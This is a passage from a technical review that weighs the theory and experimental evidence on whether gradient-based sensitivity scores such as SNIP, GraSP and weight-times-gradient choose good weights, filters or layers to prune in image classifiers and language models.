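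This result applies only to scores that add up signed products and take the absolute value at the end. It does not cover SNIP, which scores the weights only once, before training, and it does not show that absolute scores give worse networks. It supports only the conclusion that signed scores favour swaps that lower the loss when the swaps are small, while absolute scores have no such tendency.

### GradPruner and the lottery ticket analogy

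Huang and colleagues defend scoring by early gradients in the first part of their appendix, "Theoretical Analysis". They rely on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the proposal that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. They argue that gradients early in fine-tuning reveal the part of the model that matters most for the new task, and describe their method as a gradient-based generalisation of finding such subnetworks.

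This is an analogy, and the section contains no theorem. Even if the hypothesis is true and a good subnetwork exists, it doesn't follow that squared gradients will find it. The two settings are also very different. The original experiments started from random weights, trained the network fully, removed single weights by magnitude, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. GradPruner starts from a pre-trained model, trains for 1% of the planned steps, removes whole layers by squared gradients, and doesn't reset any weights.

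The identity for squared gradients would have been a better argument. If the layers trained by gradient flow, a layer's accumulated squared gradient would equal its share of the sharp fall in loss that Huang and colleagues observed in the first steps. Their procedure doesn't meet the conditions, because it freezes the main weights and trains the thin LoRA matrices instead. Under gradient flow, a layer's share of the fall would be the sum of the accumulated squared gradients of its two LoRA matrices. That sum is simpler to compute than the simulated gradient, but Huang and colleagues do not report testing it.

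Even the correct share would measure only how much a layer contributed to learning. A layer that already processes language well enough for the new task would have small gradients and a low score, even if the model could not work without it. Huang and colleagues' argument for pruning is about learning capacity and leaves out what the frozen layers already do.

According to the second part of the appendix, GradPruner is theoretically equal to isotropic merging, which averages several models with chosen coefficients. GradPruner's rule does fit this form, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 for the entries it merges and 1 and 0 for the rest. But this proves nothing about the rule's quality, because any rule for choosing between two numbers or averaging them fits the same form. Isotropic merging also assumes that matching entries play the same role in each model, and there is no reason to expect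 this of two different layers of one model.

### What newer theorems cover

No theorem in the 2025 and 2026 works below covers movement pruning's ranked mask or a score made from accumulated squared gradients. The closest result on sensitivity scores is in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* by Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026). They study what the first-layer mask looks like as the layer becomes infinitely wide, in a network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and a single training example.

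In that network, a connection's SNIP score is proportional to the product of the size of the input, the sensitivity of the output to the hidden unit, and the size of the random weight. Pham and colleagues prove that the masks converge to a fixed pattern called a graphon, which gives the probability that a connection between any input and any hidden unit survives. Under magnitude and random pruning, that probability is the same for every connection. Under SNIP, it is higher for larger inputs and for hidden units that the output is more sensitive to, and an input that is always zero loses all its connections.

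They also prove that the pruned network can still approximate any continuous function of the inputs that remain active, and they adapt a known bound on its error on new data. The bound improves when the surviving connections concentrate on informative inputs. This supports the idea that SNIP's mask carries information about the data. It doesn't show that the mask keeps the weights whose removal would increase the loss most, and a theorem about one layer's mask can't show how to divide pruning among layers.

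In this limit of one training example and a very wide layer, the absolute-value version of GraSP gives the same ranking as SNIP, because multiplying the gradient by the Hessian only rescales it. This agrees with the CIFAR-100 table, where the two scores finished within 0.2 points of each other on all three networks, although those networks were deep and trained on many examples.

*NIRVANA* (2025) connects its pruning score to later learning through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The score multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output, and the paper argues that this protects both the current output and the kernel. But a weight can have a low score and still contribute a lot to the kernel. A weight of 0.001 with an output gradient of 10 scores 0.01, and a weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.1 scores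 0.1. Pruning by this score removes the first weight before the second, although the first contributes 100 to the kernel (its squared gradient) and the second only 0.01.

The theory of learned masks is stronger when the mask is continuous. In *Mask in the Mirror*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2025) replace each parameter with a product m × w and train both factors by gradient flow, with weight decay on each. The rate at which m changes then includes −w times the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, the same quantity that movement pruning adds to its scores. But m multiplies the weight directly, whereas movement pruning uses its score only to decide whether to keep the weight.

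Jacobs and Burkholz prove that training first behaves as if it had a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks large weights most, and then shifts towards a penalty on absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The network can therefore learn before it becomes sparse. They prove convergence for loss functions without separate valleys, and optimality for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Deep networks generally don't meet these conditions. The theorems also don't apply to a mask that switches weights on and off by rank, which is where the proof by Sanh and colleagues fails.

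Other results cover magnitude pruning or leave the choice of mask open. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) derives how closely the signals in a very wide random network and its magnitude-pruned copy stay related from layer to layer. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) bounds how much the outputs can change when a given mask removes weights from one layer. The bound covers the whole path from the intact layer to the pruned one, so it doesn't treat removal as a small step. It could be used to check a mask chosen by any gradient score, but it gives no reason to expect the score to choose a good one.

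Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, prove a guarantee for a network pruned at random, without a score. Before training, they connect each hidden unit beyond the first layer to a few randomly chosen units in the layer below. With particular starting weights and step sizes, gradient descent then learns smooth functions at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. For a twice-differentiable function of four inputs, the squared error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. The pruned network still has far more parameters than data points.

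## Removal experiments: does the score predict the damage?

A sensitivity score predicts how much the loss will change when a parameter is removed. Researchers can check the prediction by setting some parameters to zero and comparing the actual change in loss, before any retraining, with the predicted change.

The experiments differ in what they remove, and a score can pass one kind of test and fail another. Some remove one filter or layer at a time and test whether the score ranks them in the same order as the measured damage. They usually report the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Others remove everything that scores below a cut-off, as pruning does, and compare the resulting loss with the loss from pruning by a different score. A few remove the highest-scoring parameters to see whether the network stops working.

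The loss differs from one batch of data to the next, which can hide a small effect from removing a unit. Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, therefore compute the loss with and without the unit on the same batch and use the difference. They keep the units already chosen for removal at zero during the test, so they measure each new unit's effect in the network it would be removed from. Each measurement takes two forward passes, so choosing 40 attention heads with 100 trials per choice would take 8,000 passes.

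### Single filters in image classifiers

In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues ranked the feature maps of two image classifiers by the measured damage from removing each map alone. They compared this "oracle" ranking with several scores, including their own sensitivity score. The table gives rank correlations across all layers, with the sensitivity score shown before and after rescaling within each layer.

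| Network and images | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Sensitivity, raw | Sensitivity, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The raw sensitivity score ordered the maps within a layer fairly well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.81, but it was not comparable across layers. Rescaling mostly fixed this. The rescaled score did much better than magnitude on the four tasks the networks had been fine-tuned for. On ImageNet, which AlexNet was originally trained on, magnitude did better.

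The 2019 version squares the product of weight and gradient and needs no rescaling. Molchanov and colleagues tested it on three larger ImageNet classifiers, using a switch on each filter's output. The next table compares it with magnitude, giving the correlation across all layers and the average of the correlations within each layer.

| Network | Sensitivity, all layers | Sensitivity, within layers | Magnitude, all layers | Magnitude, within layers |
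|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| VGG-11 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

These high correlations are the best evidence that a gradient score can estimate the damage from removing one filter. Part of the gradient score's advantage over magnitude comes from comparing layers correctly. On DenseNet-201, the gap in correlation between the two is 0.63 across all layers but only 0.11 within layers, so magnitude ranked the filters in each layer nearly as well, and its main failure was in ranking the layers themselves.

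The result also depends on where the switch is placed. On an 18-layer classifier, the correlation was 0.92 with the switch after batch normalisation and 0.30 with the switch before it. Batch normalisation cancels any change of scale that comes before it, so a switch there hardly affects the loss.

These figures all describe removing one filter from an intact network. When Molchanov and colleagues removed many filters from the 18-layer classifier without retraining, scores computed once at the start did clearly worse than scores recomputed after each step, even when the score was the measured damage from removing each filter. Optimal Brain Damage scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured damage, yet pruning by them worked badly on this network. Molchanov and colleagues had squared the scores to compute the correlation but pruned by the signed values, so they removed filters with large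 negative scores first.

### Removing most of the weights

Laurent and colleagues tested the complete pruning step on individual weights. They trained three networks with five random seeds each: a fully connected handwritten-digit classifier with about 260,000 weights, and two classifiers of small photographs, VGG-11 with 9.7 million weights and an 18-layer residual network. They then removed 98.85% of the weights from the digit network and 95.6% from each of the other two.

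They compared magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage, the sensitivity score, and a "quadratic" score that combines the gradient and curvature terms. They computed gradients and curvatures from 1,000 training examples. Using the whole training set made no difference, but results began to worsen with fewer examples. They pruned in up to 140 rounds, recomputing the scores each round and not retraining between rounds. Some runs added the penalty on large weights described earlier.

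The table gives the best average result for each score. Error is the percentage of images the network misclassifies, and its rise is in percentage points.

| Network | Measure | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Sensitivity | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Change in loss | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| | Rise in error before retraining | 72.1 | 64.9 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| | Rise in error after retraining | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
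| VGG-11 | Change in loss | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Rise in error before retraining | 56.2 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| | Rise in error after retraining | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Residual network | Change in loss | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| | Rise in error before retraining | 74.1 | 49.1 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| | Rise in error after retraining | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The sensitivity and quadratic scores preserved the loss much better than magnitude on all three networks. The two performed about equally well, so the curvature term added little for its extra computation. Optimal Brain Damage assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is no longer true after the first round of pruning. It matched the other two scores on VGG-11 but not on the other networks. Even the best scores left heavy damage. Pruning by the quadratic score raised the residual network's error rate from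 about 5% to about 26%.

Removing weights in many small steps was essential. With a single round and no penalty, Optimal Brain Damage diverged on all five seeds. Extra rounds do not help magnitude, because the weights do not change between rounds, so their ranking stays the same. The improvement in the other scores therefore came from re-estimating the loss closer to the point where the next weights would be removed.

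The schedule mattered too. Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves 4.4% of the original weights after 14 rounds. If every round instead removes the same number of weights, the last round to reach 4.4% removes about 61% of what is left, which is far too large a step for a Taylor estimate. Laurent and colleagues found that removing equal numbers of weights took roughly ten times as many rounds to reach the same loss, although the gap disappeared with enough rounds.

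### When gradient scores lose to magnitude

Other experiments reverse the ranking. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, trained small networks to separate points on a plane into two or four classes. They then removed 1,000 of each network's 3,000 hidden units in one step, without retraining. They repeated this 50 times, using different samples to compute the scores. Pruning by magnitude kept the boundary between the classes largely intact, but pruning by sensitivity or by the gradient alone left networks that misclassified a large share of the points.

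Yeom and colleagues attribute this to unstable rankings. With ten examples per class, the 250 units with the lowest sensitivity scores overlapped by 83% to 92% between samples, while the 250 with the highest scores overlapped by only 46% to 51%. The full rankings had a correlation below 0.1 between samples. Unstable rankings don't fully explain this, because layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces each unit's contribution to the output, had a correlation of only about 0.15 and still pruned well.

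The two studies are compatible. Yeom and colleagues removed a third of the units in one step, using at most 200 examples per class, while Laurent and colleagues got their best results with 140 rounds of 1,000 examples each. A gradient score used once on a small sample may do worse than a score that doesn't use gradients.

### Preserved loss and accuracy after retraining

Laurent and colleagues then retrained every pruned network with the original training settings and number of epochs. On VGG-11 and the residual network, the quadratic score's advantage over magnitude in training loss disappeared within one epoch.

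Across the VGG-11 runs, the rank correlation between the change in loss after pruning and the rise in error after retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.67 for the digit network and 0.20 for the residual network. The penalty strengths and numbers of rounds that best preserved the loss did not give the best retrained networks. To check whether poor retraining settings explained this, the researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The retrained networks improved, but the correlation did not get stronger.

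The choice of score made little difference on the residual network, where the best results of the four scores differed by only 0.1 points after retraining, no more than the variation between seeds.

Sensitivity finished 0.5 points ahead of magnitude on the digit network and on VGG-11. The comparison is slightly biased toward sensitivity, because each figure is the best across several penalty strengths and numbers of rounds. Neither setting affects magnitude, so it produced one result per seed while sensitivity produced many.

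### Breaking a language model with 1,500 weights

The experiments so far tested whether low-scoring parameters are safe to remove. Datta and colleagues instead studied the highest-scoring parameters in language models. They fine-tuned LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on coding, mathematics and commonsense reasoning, then scored every weight in the attention and feed-forward blocks by minus the weight times its gradient and ranked the scores across the whole model. Their theorems concern small relative changes in the weights, so they don't support the results of the masking experiments.

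Masking about 1,500 of LLaMA3.2-3B's weights, or 0.5 per million, brought its accuracy close to zero on most of the four tests. This happened whether the masked weights had the highest scores or the lowest. Masking the same number of weights chosen by value alone, or by gradient alone, did not cause the same drop.

With 4,000 masked weights, Qwen3-4B answered a programming question by repeating parts of the function's description instead of writing the function. With 8,000, some versions repeated a single word or digit. One version stayed fluent but divided $20 among three people when the question described four. Versions with the same number of masked weights, chosen by value or gradient, solved both problems.

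The result is good evidence that the product of weight and gradient locates fragile weights that neither factor finds alone, but it provides almost no evidence about pruning. For pruning, the lowest-ranked weights must be safe to remove all together. A score that put the 1,500 most fragile weights at the top and ordered all the others at random would pass this test perfectly. But pruning half of LLaMA3.2-3B means choosing about 1.6 billion weights to remove, a million times as many, and for those the score would be no better than chance.

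Most of the masked weights were in the last layers, with up to 6,665 in a single layer of Gemma3-12B, but the average absolute score was highest in the early and middle layers. Removing the layers with the lowest average scores could therefore discard those that hold the most fragile weights.

### Gradients against measured removal in small transformers

Ye trained small four-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each has 20 components, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block per layer. Ye scored each component by the size of its gradient, adjusted for its number of parameters, and measured how far accuracy fell after replacing the component's output with its average or with zero.

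Replacing outputs with their mean gave an average rank correlation between score and damage of 0.72 on networks that reverse a list of numbers and 0.27 on networks that sort one. Across the ten sorting networks, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34. In the sorting networks, attention-head gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the fourth, so the score favoured heads partly because of their position.

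Ye also removed the two components that the gradient most undervalued. In the reversal networks, accuracy fell by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 10.1 when the two most overvalued components were removed. This comparison is partly circular, because Ye identified both groups from the measured effects of removal. The score also leaves out the weight, so the low correlations are evidence against gradient size alone and don't test weight times gradient.

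Work on larger models acknowledges similar limits. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) removes weights from a language model to suppress one behaviour while preserving others. It uses the first-order estimate only to choose candidate weights, and cautions that the estimate can miss effects when many weights are removed at once. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier findings that units with small first-order scores, which are pruned first, can still raise the loss noticeably when removed, especially in deeper layers.

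### What a perfect single-removal score would miss

Even a score that exactly predicted the damage from each individual removal could choose a bad set of parts to remove. To measure how bad, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, built about 53,000 pruned versions of four language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They divided each model into groups of two layers and tested removing every possible set of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

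A perfect sensitivity score would choose the groups that do the least damage when removed individually. With four groups removed, this choice gave a perplexity 33% above that of the best possible choice on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma-3-4B. The groups it chooses tend to sit next to each other, and removing two nearby groups does more damage than the two separate removals added together. This extra damage fades over a distance of about ten layers. The best sets to remove without any repair are therefore spread over two or three separate places.

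The gap between the actual rise in loss and the sum of the rises from removing each group alone also grew with the number of groups removed. On Qwen3-1.7B, the gap averaged 21% of the actual rise for two groups and 50% for six. On Llama-3.1-8B, it went from 7% to 25%.

Adding a correction for every pair of groups, like the cross terms in the Taylor expansion, led to far worse choices of which groups to remove. A few groups, usually the earliest, are so important that removing any one of them more than doubles the perplexity. If removing either of two such groups raises the loss by 5, and removing both raises it by only 6 because the first removal already broke the model, the correction for the pair is −4. For four such groups, the individual increases add up to 20 and the six pair corrections add up to −24, so the total predicts that removing all four would improve the model. Su and colleagues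 found that sets chosen this way were at least 189 times worse than the best ones.

Measuring again after every removal worked better. A greedy search that did this found the best set for 13 of the 20 combinations of model and number of removed groups.

The best set of layers to remove changed again when Su and colleagues repaired the model after pruning. The repair, which needs no training, fits a linear map that approximates a run of removed layers and builds the map into the layer before them. One map can account for the interactions within a run, so the best sets became one or two runs of neighbouring layers. Removing the set that was best without repair, then repairing the model, gave a perplexity 5% to 33% higher than that of the best repaired model.

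Su and colleagues also derived a gradient score for this setting. For each token, it multiplies the error left after the repair by the gradient at that point in the network, and then it sums the squares of these products. Squaring prevents errors on different tokens from cancelling, as they can in the plain first-order sum, which ranked blocks inconsistently across models. Removal with repair also disturbs the network less than removal alone, so a Taylor estimate should be more accurate.

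## Shuffling experiments: does it matter which weights the score picked?

A pruned network may train well because the score found the weights that matter, or because it kept a sensible number of weights in each layer. The shuffling test separates these explanations by randomly rearranging a finished mask's zeros and ones within each layer, then training the network with the new mask. Every layer keeps as many weights as before, but in different positions. If accuracy stays the same, only the layer proportions mattered.

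A shuffled mask differs from ordinary random pruning because it keeps the same number of weights in each layer as the score did. Suppose a score keeps 500 of the 1,000 weights in a small layer and 1,000 of the 100,000 weights in a large one. The shuffled mask also keeps 500 and 1,000, but random pruning at the same overall sparsity keeps about 1.5% of each layer, which leaves only about 15 weights in the small one. A score can therefore easily beat random pruning just by keeping more of the small layer.

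Researchers often run two related tests. Re-initialisation keeps the mask but draws new random starting values for the remaining weights. If the weights chosen by a score such as SNIP had unusually good starting values, replacing those values should lower accuracy. Inversion removes the highest-scoring weights and keeps the lowest-scoring ones, which should greatly reduce accuracy if the ranking is right.

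### Four image classifiers pruned before training

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues ran all three tests on masks made before training. They used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three or five random seeds each. They pruned each network by SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or magnitude, then trained it for the full schedule.

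They compared these masks with two benchmarks that use information from the end of training. The first is magnitude pruning after training, which removes the smallest weights of the trained network. The second, lottery ticket rewinding, also removes the smallest weights, but resets the remaining ones to their values from early in training (here, between steps 1,000 and 6,000) and trains them again. Rewinding saves no computation, but it shows how accurate a network can be when it is sparse from an early step.

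The table gives the highest sparsity at which each method kept the full accuracy of the unpruned network.

| Network | Random | SNIP | SynFlow | Magnitude after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 89.3% | 79% | 96.5% |

On VGG-16, SNIP needs 41% of the weights to keep full accuracy, while magnitude pruning after training needs 6.9%. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, no method that pruned before training kept full accuracy at a higher sparsity than random pruning did, but magnitude pruning after training kept it with 73.8% and 67.2% of the weights removed, respectively.

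The early methods generally beat random pruning, but none of them was best everywhere. Even magnitude pruning at initialisation stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the best early method on VGG-16 at sparsities up to 93.1%, and within 2.1 points on ResNet-18 at sparsities up to 96.5%.

Shuffling the masks within each layer left accuracy unchanged or improved it for all four methods. Re-initialising the surviving weights did not change accuracy. Both changes lowered accuracy when Frankle and colleagues applied them to magnitude pruning after training.

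The result is easiest to understand for magnitude pruning. Before training, a weight's size is random and unrelated to the task, but wide layers start with smaller weights and so lose a larger share of them. When Frankle and colleagues started every layer with the same variance instead, magnitude pruning removed the same share of each layer's weights and did no better than random pruning. The change didn't affect SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, so their layer proportions don't come from the initial scale of the weights.

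Shuffling improved SynFlow at the highest sparsities on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18. SynFlow tends to remove whole units because, once a unit loses an outgoing weight, fewer paths run through its incoming weights, so their scores fall and they are more likely to be pruned in the next round. At the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training kept full accuracy, SynFlow had emptied 69% of the channels in ResNet-18, compared with 32% for SNIP. Shuffling cut SynFlow's figure to 3.5%.

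Inversion lowered accuracy for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow, but this doesn't show that the order within a layer matters, because inversion also changes the layer proportions. Reversing the SNIP ranking, for example, removes the highest-scoring weights first, and those are concentrated in the small layers. Inversion made no difference for GraSP. Keeping the weights that supposedly help the gradient least worked as well as keeping those that supposedly help it most, which supports Lubana and Dick's objection to the score.

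Good layer proportions don't fully explain the results either, because the methods divided the pruning across layers very differently and still reached similar accuracy. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP more than 60%, yet the best and worst early methods were less than one percentage point apart in accuracy. Copying the proportions of a good mask is also not enough to match its accuracy. On the three ResNets, GraSP's proportions were the most similar to those of magnitude pruning after training, but GraSP wasn't the most accurate early method on any of them.

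The four networks are convolutional, so each weight acts at every position in the image. In a fully connected network, each first-layer weight connects to one pixel, so the choice of weights could matter more. Frankle and colleagues tested this on a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, and found that shuffling and re-initialisation affected SNIP only at the higher sparsities. In this setting, according to the theorem by Pham and colleagues, SNIP should favour connections from informative inputs.

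### Scoring on scrambled data

A score that finds the weights that matter for a task should need data from that task. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested this by corrupting the data during pruning. They gave every image a random label and shuffled its pixels, computed the mask, and then trained the pruned network on the real images. They applied the test to SNIP, GraSP, and a method that trains the network, prunes the smallest weights, and resets the rest to their initial values.

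On a 19-layer VGG network and a 32-layer ResNet, corrupted data produced masks as good as those from real data, and shuffling the masks within layers did no harm either. For masks that came from a trained network, this seems to conflict with the sensitivity that Frankle and colleagues found. The difference is that Su, Chen and colleagues reset the weights all the way to initialisation. Other rewinding experiments had already found that such masks lose their advantage unless the weights come from slightly later in training.

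They then dropped the scores. They noticed that the good masks kept a smaller fraction of the weights in deeper layers, and wrote a simple formula to match. For layer *l* of a ResNet with *L* layers, the fraction kept is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1). In a ten-layer network, this gives relative values of 110 for the first layer, 42 for the fifth and 2 for the tenth. The output layer doesn't follow the formula and always keeps 30% of its weights. Within each layer, the method chooses which weights to keep at random, without using data or gradients. The table compares the test accuracy of these "random tickets" with that of SNIP and GraSP.

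| Network and images | Sparsity | Unpruned | SNIP | GraSP | Random tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 72.6% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 98% | 72.6% | 10.8% | 68.3% | 69.0% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 74.6% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 98% | 74.6% | 48.0% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| ResNet32, TinyImageNet | 90% | 62.9% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
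| ResNet32, TinyImageNet | 98% | 62.9% | 32.1% | 39.4% | 43.9% |

The random tickets perform as well as the masks chosen by the scores at 90% sparsity and better than SNIP at 98%, where SNIP nearly empties some layers. But Su, Chen and colleagues copied the shape of their formula from masks that SNIP, GraSP and magnitude had produced. The scores therefore helped reveal a useful pattern of layer proportions, which the formula can now reproduce without them.

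Su, Chen and colleagues report a milder test, with half the training data, of a method that prunes a trained network by magnitude and continues from the trained weights. Halving the data lowered the ResNet's accuracy at 90% sparsity from 94.1% to 93.0%. This shows that the method as a whole depends on the data, but not that the mask does, because the surviving weights had also learned from half as many images.

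### Pruning after some training

The scores may fail before training because of a flaw in the scores or because the network is untrained. To find out which, Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while, pruned them, and then ran the whole training schedule again. Networks pruned later with SNIP, SynFlow or magnitude pruning were more accurate. Random pruning gave the same accuracy whenever it was done, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

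Shuffling also began to hurt. For magnitude, this started after about 5,000 steps on ResNet-20, 10,000 on VGG-16 and 4,000 on ResNet-18, or between 10 and 26 passes through the data. SNIP behaved much like magnitude at the one sparsity where it was tracked throughout training. This is good evidence that sensitivity scores can identify important individual weights in a network that has learned something.

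When networks were pruned at the end of training, across many sparsities, shuffling affected some methods more than others. It clearly hurt magnitude pruning, whose mask on ResNet-20 kept full accuracy up to 73.8% sparsity, but only up to 49% after shuffling or re-initialisation. SNIP's original mask did much better than the shuffled one on ResNet-18, slightly better on ResNet-20 and no better on VGG-16. SynFlow's masks improved with later pruning on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but so did the shuffled versions, which suggests that training mainly improved the share of weights SynFlow kept in each layer. GraSP gained little from later pruning, and shuffling its masks had little effect.

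Waiting to prune also loses much of the saving that early pruning is meant to provide. Magnitude pruning matched the accuracy of rewinding to the weights of step 1,000 or 2,000 only when it took place at step 25,000 on ResNet-20, 26,000 on VGG-16 and 36,000 on ResNet-18, which is 40% to 46% of the way through training. A good early mask evidently exists, but neither the weights nor the gradients at that stage were enough to find it.

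Dynamic sparse training does not need to find the final mask early. The network is sparse from the start, and the method removes some weights and adds others at regular intervals. It therefore applies the removal score many times to partly trained weights, and can correct a bad choice later. *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (Nowak, Grooten and colleagues, 2023) compared several removal criteria in this setting, including some that use gradients. Most gave similar results. The differences grew when very few weights remained, and plain magnitude then usually did best. However, according to Frankle and colleagues, one leading method had to train for five times as long as usual to match pruning after training.

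### Random channels in trained networks

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) also compared scores with random choice, removing whole filters from a trained VGG-16 in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*. They removed the same fraction of filters from every convolutional layer, so the proportion removed from each layer did not depend on the score. They worked from the last layer to the first, fine-tuning for one epoch after each, and finished with 12 epochs on a tenth of the ImageNet training images. The unpruned network's accuracy was 69.9%.

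| Filters removed per layer | Random | Magnitude | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| 75% | 41.5% | 43.6% | 37.9% |

The gradient score did worse than random choice at every level. Mittal and colleagues call it "sensitivity", but it leaves out the weights, so the result is weak evidence about SNIP or the score of Molchanov and colleagues. Of the six scores they tried on VGG-16, only magnitude clearly beat random choice, and its advantage almost disappeared when they fine-tuned on all the data. On ResNet-50, random choice beat magnitude by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

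One explanation is that fine-tuning repairs almost any moderate damage. Starting from trained filters still helps, whichever ones survive. Mittal and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with half as many filters from random weights, and it reached only 61.9%, about five points less than a trained network fine-tuned after losing half its filters.

Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, instead randomised the proportion of channels kept in each layer. For each score, they drew 100 random sets of proportions that met a computation target and used the score to choose the channels within each layer. They adjusted the remaining weights to keep each layer's outputs close to the original, briefly fine-tuned the five most accurate networks, and then fine-tuned the best one for 25 epochs. The six scores included two magnitude scores and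 the squared sum of weight times gradient over a channel.

On ResNet-50, with about 70% of the computation left, error ranged from 24.3% to 24.8% across the scores. A magnitude score was best, and the gradient score gave 24.7%. On ResNet-18, with about half the computation left, error ranged from 34.5% to 35.3%, and the gradient score came second with 34.7%. The ranking of the scores changed from one network to the next. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 for 100 epochs instead of 25 lowered its error by 0.75 points, more than the gap between the best and worst scores on that network.

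This shows that the scores are nearly interchangeable at mild pruning levels. They could still be better than chance, since Li, Adamczewski and colleagues never compared them with choosing the channels within a layer at random. Picking the best of 100 networks may also hide each score's worst masks.

### Recomputing the score in rounds

Several papers accept that one-shot scores fail before training and try to repair them. SNIP computes its gradients on the intact network, but the weights it keeps will work in a network that may have lost 99% of its connections. *Progressive Skeletonization* (de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores weights by their sensitivity in the network that remains after pruning. This is circular, because the mask is chosen using scores that depend on the mask.

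Iterative SNIP and FORCE both remove weights over many rounds. Each round removes the same fraction of the remaining weights and then computes new gradients. With 300 rounds and a target of 99% sparsity, each round removes about 1.5% of what is left. Iterative SNIP removes weights permanently. FORCE sets removed weights to zero but stores their original values, so they still receive a gradient and a score and can come back in a later round.

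The improvement at extreme sparsity was very large. On CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, SNIP with one batch of data fell to chance accuracy (10%) on both ResNet-50 and VGG19, while random pruning gave about 75% and 82%. At 99.9%, both iterative methods still exceeded 80%. But much of SNIP's failure at 99% came from noise. Averaging its score over 300 batches, still in a single round, raised accuracy from 10% to almost 90%. Recomputing the score became essential only beyond 99% sparsity.

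The results on ImageNet are less clear.

| Method | VGG19, 90% sparsity | VGG19, 95% | ResNet-50, 90% | ResNet-50, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 73.1% | 73.1% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| FORCE | 70.2% | 65.8% | 64.9% | 59.0% |
| Iterative SNIP | 69.8% | 65.9% | 63.7% | 54.7% |
| SNIP | 68.5% | 63.8% | 61.5% | 44.3% |
| GraSP | 69.5% | 67.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| Random | 64.2% | 56.6% | 64.6% | 57.2% |

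On VGG19 every score beats random pruning. On ResNet-50, which has far fewer excess parameters, random pruning beats SNIP at both sparsities, and FORCE beats random pruning by only 0.3 and 1.8 points. Differences between implementations can be larger than these gaps. Frankle and colleagues got 65.7% accuracy from ordinary SNIP on ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, which is higher than FORCE's accuracy here, although their unpruned network was only 0.6 points better than the one used here.

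Frankle and colleagues also ran the shuffling test on SNIP with the score recomputed over 100 rounds. At the less extreme sparsities they studied, the extra rounds didn't meaningfully change accuracy, and shuffling the mask still did no harm. Recomputing the score therefore seems to help mostly by preventing layer collapse, not by choosing better weights within a layer. No shuffling result at 99.9% sparsity confirms or contradicts this.

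### Adding curvature before training

Gollini Navarrete and colleagues argue that curvature is the missing factor. They trained a small network to separate two handwritten digits and found that the weights moved furthest along the directions in which the loss curved most at initialisation. They conclude that an untrained network already contains information about what to preserve.

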